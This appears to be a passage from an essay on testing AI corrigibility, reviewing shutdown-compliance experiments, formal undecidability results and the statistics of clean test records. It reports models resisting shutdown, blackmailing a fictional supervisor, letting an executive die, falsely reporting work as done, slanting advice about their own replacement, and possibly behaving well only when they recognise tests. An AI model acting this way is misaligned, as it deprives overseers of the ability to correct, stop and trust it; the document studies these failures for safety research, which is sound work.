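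His post considers two such properties. One comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which studies trained models that themselves search for good actions. Such a model may represent what its designers want, and its own objective may point to that representation, so that its aims change when it learns that the designers' wishes have changed. Hubinger warns that this is unstable, because a slightly wrong pointer leads to an agent that looks corrigible but isn't. He hopes to reduce the problem by pointing only to people's short-term preferences, which would include preferences about correcting the pointer.

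The other property is indifference, which he describes as a "stop gradient" in the agent's world model. The agent can predict whether the operator will press the button, but when it searches for good actions, it ignores their effect on whether the button is pressed. An inspector would look for this gap in the search. He thinks such gaps may be fairly common, because an agent that wants accurate beliefs updates them instead of changing the world to match them.

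Even if the inspector verifies the gap, the agent's search may produce a new policy that lacks it, so the inspector also has to check that the agent passes the restriction on. Like other indifferent agents, the agent also has no reason to keep the operator informed.

The main weakness of the mechanistic view is that nobody has a finished definition of what an inspector should look for. When the researcher Wei Dai asked in the comments what exactly Hubinger meant by one form of corrigibility, Hubinger replied that there was not yet a definition he would be happy with. But the view has an advantage when the pump is sound, because the conditional steerer still contains its routine for distracting the operator, and an inspector who could read the agent would find it.

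### Opposite goals behind one policy

If intentions show up in how an agent responds to changes, then perhaps a complete enough list of its responses would reveal its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it would not. They split an agent into a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a planner p, which turns what it wants into a policy, so that p(R) = π. Their question is whether π determines R. Two agents are enough to show the difficulty:

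- One gives 1 point to whatever the candid agent would do and 0 to anything else, and always picks the action with the most points.
- The other gives −1 point to whatever the candid agent would do and 0 to anything else, and always picks the action with the fewest points.

Two agents can both behave like the candid agent in every situation, even though one prefers what it does and the other prefers every alternative. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward function, since the proof assumes that the whole policy is known.

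The obvious reply is that the upside-down agent is a silly hypothesis and that we should prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra symbols, so the two descriptions are almost equally simple. A description in which the planner ignores the reward altogether is among the simplest of all. (They call these results semi-formal, because program length depends on the computer language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.)

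Their own concern is an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching them. They conclude that it needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or rationality, which observation can't supply. Ward and colleagues make such an assumption when they require an agent to choose the best policy under every intervention, which excludes the upside-down agent from the start. Intentions then reduce to further counterfactuals about behaviour, but only because of that assumption.

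The assumption is reasonable for an agent that competently adapts to many changes, and it may not matter much when the assumption fails. If the upside-down agent obeys in every situation, its hidden distaste for obeying does not harm the operator. It would harm her only if somebody "repaired" the agent by making it pick the action with the most points.

### What retraining would do

The comparison therefore has to include changes to the agent itself, usually retraining. Hudson describes an agent that becomes aware of its situation during training and acts as its developers want so that they will not change its goals any further. This faking agent reports every fault because a lie might lead to retraining.

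We can apply Ward and colleagues' test by supposing that the agent is guaranteed to keep its goals whatever it reports. A faking agent then no longer has a reason to be candid, while an agent that is candid for other reasons stays candid. The two act alike whenever retraining remains possible, but their full policies differ because a policy also covers what the agent does if it learns that nobody can retrain it.

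Another counterfactual about retraining isn't in the policy at all, namely what the agent would do afterwards. Take two tiny networks that multiply their input x by two stored numbers. One stores 1 and 1, and the other stores 2 and 0.5, so both return x for every input. Now train each for one step, with the input 1, the target output 0 and the standard gradient rule (half the squared error as the loss, and a step size of 0.1):

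| | Stored numbers before | Output for x = 1 | Stored numbers after | New output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Network B | 2 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.95 and 0.3 | 0.585 |

The same correction moves B more than twice as far as A. Two agents can thus act alike in every situation and still differ in how they respond to correction, which is part of corrigibility. An engineer who has to rely on retraining would want to know about this difference, even though it isn't a motive and neither network resists anything. She can learn about it only by examining the parameters or retraining a copy.

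If corrigibility includes being correctable in practice, two agents with the same policy may not be equally corrigible. A policy describes how an agent would respond to changes in its surroundings, but correctability also depends on other counterfactuals, about what would happen if the agent itself were changed.

### Adding the agent's reasoning to the log

A defender of trace specifications could reply that the log should also record what happens inside the agent. For language models, the easiest addition is the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer. If the clinging agent writes that an honest report would get it switched off, a rule can forbid it from acting on that thought.

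This works only as far as the text reflects the computation behind the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews earlier tests of it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes write a justification for an answer that other factors had already determined. Tamera Lanham and colleagues intervened on the text itself:

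- They cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer stayed the same.
- They inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed.
- They reworded the reasoning while keeping its meaning.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler.

If the answer survives mistakes or filler, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

Research from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, and isn't a fixed property of a model. In one comparison it describes, three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison used only one kind of misleading hint on one set of exam questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) deals with models whose written thoughts and final answers diverge, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) with reasoning that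 may play no causal part in the answer. The title of *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) states the most sceptical position. By contrast, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued in 2025, on the blog of the evaluation organisation METR, that the text may be highly informative even where it is "unfaithful". These views can be compatible, because a monitor can learn a good deal from a text that leaves things out.

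A log alone can't show whether an agent's written reasoning produced its report. One agent may derive its report from the reasoning, while another may choose the report first and then write the same reasoning to match. Because both leave the same trace, Lanham and colleagues had to change the text to tell such cases apart.

Trace specifications would fail even if the agent's written reasoning were perfectly faithful. When the pump is sound and the operator stays in her chair, the conditional steerer may honestly write that the gauge is normal and that it will report "fine", and the candid agent writes the same. A faithful text records the reasoning that took place, and the steerer has had no occasion to reason about distracting anyone. The text would reveal the difference only if the steerer happened to mention its plans for other occasions.

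### Adding the program to the log

A log could instead begin with a complete copy of the agent's program. The argument from equal traces would then no longer apply, as with Byrnes's God's-eye histories, because "the program at the start of the trace belongs to a corrigible agent" would formally be a trace property.

But this works only because the program encodes what the agent would do on every branch, and somebody still has to work that out. The verdict doesn't depend on the recorded events and would be the same if the agent had never run. LTL doesn't help, because its formulas would need a ready-made label for "corrigible program", and all the difficulty lies in assigning that label.

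In general, no algorithm can assign it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. Two programs with the same behaviour either both have such a property or both lack it.

The proof for the pump is short. It uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Now suppose somebody has a checker that can always tell whether an agent will remain candid. Take any program Q and build an agent as follows:

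1. It behaves like the candid agent and runs one step of Q after each inspection.
2. If Q ever finishes, it reports "fine" on every pump from then on.

This agent remains candid for ever exactly if Q never finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but particular programs may still be checkable. Anyone can check the pump agents in this example, since each is a table with a few entries. A language model that reads a limited amount of text and gives one answer can also be checked in principle, because the number of possible inputs is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and 1,000 of them per input, there are about 10^4,699 inputs, which is too many to test. If the model can store notes and run other programs without limit, it is no longer guaranteed to be checkable even in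 principle.

Rice's theorem also gives some support to Hubinger's preference for mechanisms, because it covers only properties of behaviour. Whether a program contains a routine that reads the camera is a fact about its text, which a simple search can establish. An engineer can therefore look for a recognisable structure that guarantees corrigible behaviour. Her criterion will reject some corrigible programs, because Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts exactly the corrigible ones. This is a much less serious limitation than that of a cautious trace specification, which had to reject every agent that was ever left running. She may reject thousands of acceptable designs and still keep one that works.

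### What Nayebi proves

Nayebi applies the same kind of argument to corrigibility. A designer would build the five ranked values into an agent and make every subagent inherit them, but an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi therefore asks whether anyone can verify an arbitrary agent after such an attack, and proves in Proposition 4 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of an agent and an environment, whether the agent has some chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that commits a violation if a given program halts and otherwise does nothing.

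Simulating all the ways the run could go will eventually find a violation if one is possible, but if none is possible, the simulation never ends, and the verifier has no general method for determining that she can stop. A corollary extends the result to agents that can consult an oversight procedure, such as a debate between AI systems, as if it were an infallible oracle. Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response, and expects that people will not accept the restriction.

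A time limit makes the problem easier. According to Proposition 5, a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of a violation within a limited number of steps, and a developer can prove the result without revealing the agent's parameters. The claim is plausible only if possible violations are not extremely rare. For example, an agent could toss a coin for each unknown in a hard logic puzzle and distract the operator only if the tosses solve it. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm, randomised or not, can decide this for every puzzle.

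Under both propositions, whether an agent passes also depends on its environment. The conditional steerer therefore passes in any environment where the operator never moves to press the button, no matter how long the verifier watches.

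## Sampling the unobserved branches in experiments

An engineer can estimate what a software agent would have done if the operator had pressed the switch. She takes the record up to a chosen moment, changes one thing, restarts the agent from there and watches what it does. The counterfactual then becomes an ordinary run with its own trace. But each test covers only the branches that somebody thought to create, and the largest test so far creates the branch in which a shutdown request arrives.

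### Inserting a shutdown request

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) take a recording of an AI agent at work, cut it at some point, add a shutdown request and ask a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. They count postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

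The experiments, run in 2026, covered seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B. The recordings came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains conversations between developers and coding agents. With six requests and ten cutting points, this makes 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

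| Source | Stopped | Did not comply | Neither stopped nor did more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The last column covers replies such as empty or garbled ones, which would also matter to an operator in a hurry. Fable 5 has a non-compliance rate of zero on Terminal-Bench, but it registered a stop in only 93.9 per cent of the tests.

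Rates of non-compliance varied widely with the request and its timing. Qwen failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests, but in 27.5 per cent of those where the request cited a production emergency. Its overall Terminal-Bench rate fell from 21.6 per cent near the start of the recordings to 2.9 per cent near the end. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent over the same stretch. Testing one request at one moment would therefore reveal little about either model.

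The recorded work can come from a model other than the one being tested. In SWE-chat, for example, a model may have to continue a session that a different model began. The tests can therefore put a model in situations it would never have got into by itself, and which its own logs would never show.

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests in which the request arrived as plain text. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was much higher for most models:

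| Model | With signature check available | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |

Checking signatures may not have caused the improvement, because the instructions also identified a trusted operator and each request included a reminder that it was signed. GPT-5.6-Sol checked only 7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench requests and still stopped in 99.7 per cent of the tests. Agents also sometimes continued after a successful check. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

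Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The agent should ignore these requests. Without a signature check, Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests and Grok for 15. Qwen stopped for none, but under the same conditions it also failed to comply with nearly half of the genuine requests. An agent that obeys any shutdown request is easy for its operators to switch off, but outsiders can switch it off too.

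In causal terms, inserting a request is the intervention do(press), so these tests sample obedience but not steering. The reassuring agent and the conditional steerer would both get perfect scores. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when anyone sends a request. The experiment also tests obedience only up to the agent's reply and doesn't check that a process has ended for good.

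### One trace, several explanations

When an agent carries on after a shutdown warning, the trace doesn't show why. In the best-known example, published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025, still answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

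The behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model may be trying to keep running. It may be trying to finish the task after receiving two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them. Or it may have interpreted getting past the shutdown as part of the puzzle. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to change the situation so that the explanations predict different behaviour.

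Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning partway through the task | 7% |
| Same, with advance notice that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Same, with a clear statement that allowing shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
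| Same, with the threat that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt by the model to save its answers first. The 7 per cent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. The older OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

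The last two versions are the most informative. If the model wanted to keep running, it would have had more reason to resist when it faced deletion, and it would still have had a reason after finishing its maths. If it was trying to complete its task, it would have had no reason to resist once the task was done. The results fit the second explanation better.

The results don't rule out a general preference for staying on. A model could have this preference but care more about following explicit orders, and it would then comply in all three versions. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the model may well recognise that avoiding shutdown serves its goals, and that a clear instruction outweighs this reasoning. One of the investigators replied that the wish to finish one particular task is enough to explain the results. He claimed only that this experiment was no longer evidence for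 a more general drive, not that the drive was absent.

Schlatter and colleagues had less success with clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Google DeepMind's team tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and also found them less effective than the prompt it had written. One difference is that DeepMind's prompt told the model that it could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem.

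These explanations matter to an engineer because they call for different repairs. If the agent resists because its instructions conflict, she can rewrite them, just as removing a form would fix the lazy agent. The explanations matter less to an operator whose agent won't stop, even if it is only trying to finish her maths problems. Her instructions may be ambiguous too.

### When the agent sees the press coming

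To catch the conditional steerer, a test has to show the agent that somebody is about to switch it off. Aengus Lynch and colleagues did this in 2025. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The experiment intervened on the supervisor's wish to stop the model, at a point when nobody had yet pressed a shutdown button. Inserting a shutdown request skips this branch. Other models of the time behaved similarly, and Fortune (2025) gives a rate of 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

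An earlier test, which Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, varied what the model knew about its replacement. The Decoder reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when its replacement would have similar values. According to PC Gamer, the rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement did not share its values. The model may therefore have been acting partly to protect its values, but that was probably not its only reason. The model had also been instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, so the 84 per cent figure depends on a prompt that encouraged this kind of thinking.

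Lynch and colleagues also built a scenario in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Fortune reports that most models took actions that led to his death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his plans. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived", which is a good reason not to treat the results as rates for ordinary use. But a policy covers contrived situations too, and a single run in which the agent makes a threat shows that its policy includes threats in some situations.

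The supervisor and the executive were fictional, so these experiments show what models attempt but not whether the attempts would succeed. An attempt is enough to count against an agent's corrigibility, and a grader can often recognise one from the text alone. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), for example, the grader must judge what a reply tries to do about a shutdown, and polite wording doesn't excuse an attempt to delay it.

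False reports are harder to recognise because they may not mention shutdown. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents and found that all of them sometimes withheld failures or claimed work they had not done. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception under pressure than in neutral conditions in all three tasks. One agent could not reach the system where it had to revoke some passwords and other credentials, recognised this, and then reported the job as complete. Its motive may have had nothing to do with shutdown, but a reader of the report would have no reason to step in.

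Advice can be slanted without containing a false statement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test results. Each model answered twice on the same evidence, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor. A recommendation to keep the current system looks less like honest caution about the cost of switching if the same model recommends the switch when it would be the successor. Most of the models reversed themselves this way in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 per cent.

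The comparison shows that the advice depends on the role, but the cause may not be a wish to survive. A model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would also get a high score. Either kind of model would be a poor adviser on its own replacement. Testing whether its advice would change an operator's decision would require an experiment with an operator.

### A test in which the operator decides

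A direct test of steering would compare what operators do with and without the agent's influence. The experimenter prepares some sound pumps and some faulty ones, and assigns operators to them at random. Half of the operators read the agent's report before deciding, while the other half read a report from an independent inspector and the agent cannot reach them. The experimenter then compares how often the two groups press the switch.

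The following numbers are invented. Suppose one pump in ten is faulty and the inspector is always right. Operators press after 80 per cent of "fault" reports and, out of general caution, after 5 per cent of "fine" reports.

| Source of the report | Presses, faulty pumps | Presses, sound pumps | Presses, all pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspector | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Candid agent | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
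| Reassuring agent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Agent that reports "fault" at random in one run out of ten | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Conditional steerer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent with random reports matches the inspector exactly in the last column, so the experimenter has to count faulty and sound pumps separately. The refusing agent would get the same results as the candid one, because the test measures only presses, not what happens after them. Inserting a shutdown request easily catches the refusing agent, so the two tests complement each other.

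The agent must have no access to the second group. If the conditional steerer kept its camera and alarm there, it would distract those operators too, and the two groups would look alike. In the first group, the agent must have every means of influence it would have in normal use. The experimenter can also privately tell some operators to stop the agent at a set time, whatever they read, which creates many more occasions on which the steerer would reveal itself.

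The test doesn't need very many people to detect a large effect. If operators pressed for 160 of 200 faulty pumps after the inspector's report and for 100 of 200 after the agent's, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 21 to 39. Detecting an agent that steers one operator in a hundred would take tens of thousands of people.

The groups can differ without any steering, since the agent may have misread its gauge or may know that a leak is harmless when the inspector doesn't. The experimenter therefore has to know which pumps should be stopped. Because each operator sees only one report, the comparison gives an average effect and can't distinguish operators like Anna, who would have decided differently, from those like Beth, who would have left the switch alone anyway.

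The independent report is also useful outside the laboratory. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence, and lists an independent basis for judgment among the requirements for oversight.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare an agent's own report with an independent one in this way, but researchers have tried parts of the design. In *"Trust me on this"*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) studied 160 people who had to decide when to take over from a simulated self-driving car. The car drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. Participants watched five recorded drives, then saw pairs of new scenes and chose the one in each pair where they would take control. Those who had seen a more representative selection of drives chose better. All the recordings were genuine, so the choice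 of recordings can affect when people intervene even if nothing they see is false, and an agent that made that choice itself could influence them in this way.

An older experiment tested whether a robot's plea affects people's decisions to switch it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people spent about ten minutes with a robot and then chose whether to switch it off. The robot objected in half of the conditions and stayed silent in the others. People left it on more often when it objected. An experimenter controlled the robot from another room, so the study measured how operators respond and provides no evidence about machines' motives. But unlike the tests of language models above, it compared decisions with and without an attempt at influence.

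### What a clean record can rule out

An engineer could try watching the agent for longer instead, but the rarer the faults, the more inspections this takes. In the inspection example, where one pump in ten is faulty, a candid agent would report "fine" 29 times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047), and 29 is the shortest run that meets this threshold. If only one pump in a hundred were faulty, the engineer would need 299 inspections.

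Even then, she can't conclude that the agent is 95 per cent likely to be reassuring her. If one agent in a hundred is reassuring and the rest are candid, the probability that she has a reassuring one is still only about 18 per cent after 29 reports of "fine". She can find out much faster by deliberately damaging a pump and seeing what the agent reports. A single "fine" would then rule out a candid agent, unless its gauge is dirty.

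The same arithmetic limits what she can learn when an agent passes every test. If an agent fails with probability p in each of 300 independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0099. So if she sees no failures in 300 trials, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, she needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

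*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents with collective rewards, contains a real case of this size. In 300 simulated runs with 2,400 agents, no agent revoked a human committee's control, although at least 88 per cent of the agents considered doing so in their reasoning. The limit of 1 per cent applies to runs rather than agents, because agents in the same run influence one another and so are not independent trials. The runs also came from different stages of training, so the limit for any one stage is higher.

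The overseers also heard fewer concerns as training went on, even though the record of obedience stayed unbroken. Early in training, at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run. From step 100 onwards, agents raised concerns with the inspector or the committee in at most 7 per cent of runs. The agents weren't necessarily steering the overseers, since there may have been less to report. But an engineer who counted only attempts to take control would have missed the change.

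Dependence between trials weakens the *ShutdownMod* results in a similar way. Four of the seven models had no non-compliant responses in about 3,000 SWE-chat tests each. If the tests were independent, this would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But they all came from the same 50 sessions. If an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the session, there are effectively only 50 trials, and as many as 5.8 per cent of similar sessions might produce failures. Biyani and colleagues warn that their error bars can shrink to zero when no failures occur, even though the risk may not be zero.

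All these limits apply only to situations like those in the test. Suppose an agent distracts its operator only when a shutdown would interrupt a job that has been running for more than a week. If no test includes such a job, neither 300 nor 300 million clean trials provide any evidence about this behaviour. If the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 test situations on average, 300 trials have a 3 per cent chance of including it. At the same rate, an agent that handles a million situations after release would encounter it about a hundred times.

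The engineer can search for triggers instead of waiting for them to turn up, for example by having another AI system generate thousands of unusual situations. If she finds one, she has proved that the agent is unsafe in that situation. If she finds none, she can't use that result to estimate how often the agent will encounter a trigger, because she didn't draw the situations at random from those it will meet.

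### Agents that recognise tests

One possible trigger is the absence of a test. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects an experiment, and steers when it doesn't, would pass every experiment it recognises.

Suppose an agent resists shutdown in 10 per cent of the cases it believes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, an experimenter will see it resist in 0.5 per cent of them. In 300 tests, it has about a 22 per cent chance of showing no resistance. The experimenter would then put its failure rate below 1 per cent, although the rate in real use is 10 per cent.

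Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number that remained after advance notice. A model that treats the task as a puzzle may disable a shutdown script that it would leave alone in real use. So recognition alone doesn't show whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

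Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using real developer sessions. They asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Source | Before the shutdown exchange | With the shutdown exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
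| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The SWE-chat score rises sharply once the request appears, but ends close to 0.807, the average that the same judges gave to a separate set of transcripts from real use. So the judges found these tests about as suspicious as real use. The tested models may be better or worse than the judges at spotting tests, and the scores don't show whether suspicion changed how the models behaved.

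Realistic material helps less in tests for steering. An inserted request needs only a recording and one extra message, whereas a steering test needs an operator who seems to be deciding something and an agent that has some way to influence her. The more of this the experimenter has to invent, the more easily the agent can notice that it is being tested. The experimenter could instead use real operators in their normal jobs and randomly assign some of them to receive independent reports. The agent would then have little to recognise as a test, but any steering the experiment detected would have affected a real operator in charge of a real pump.
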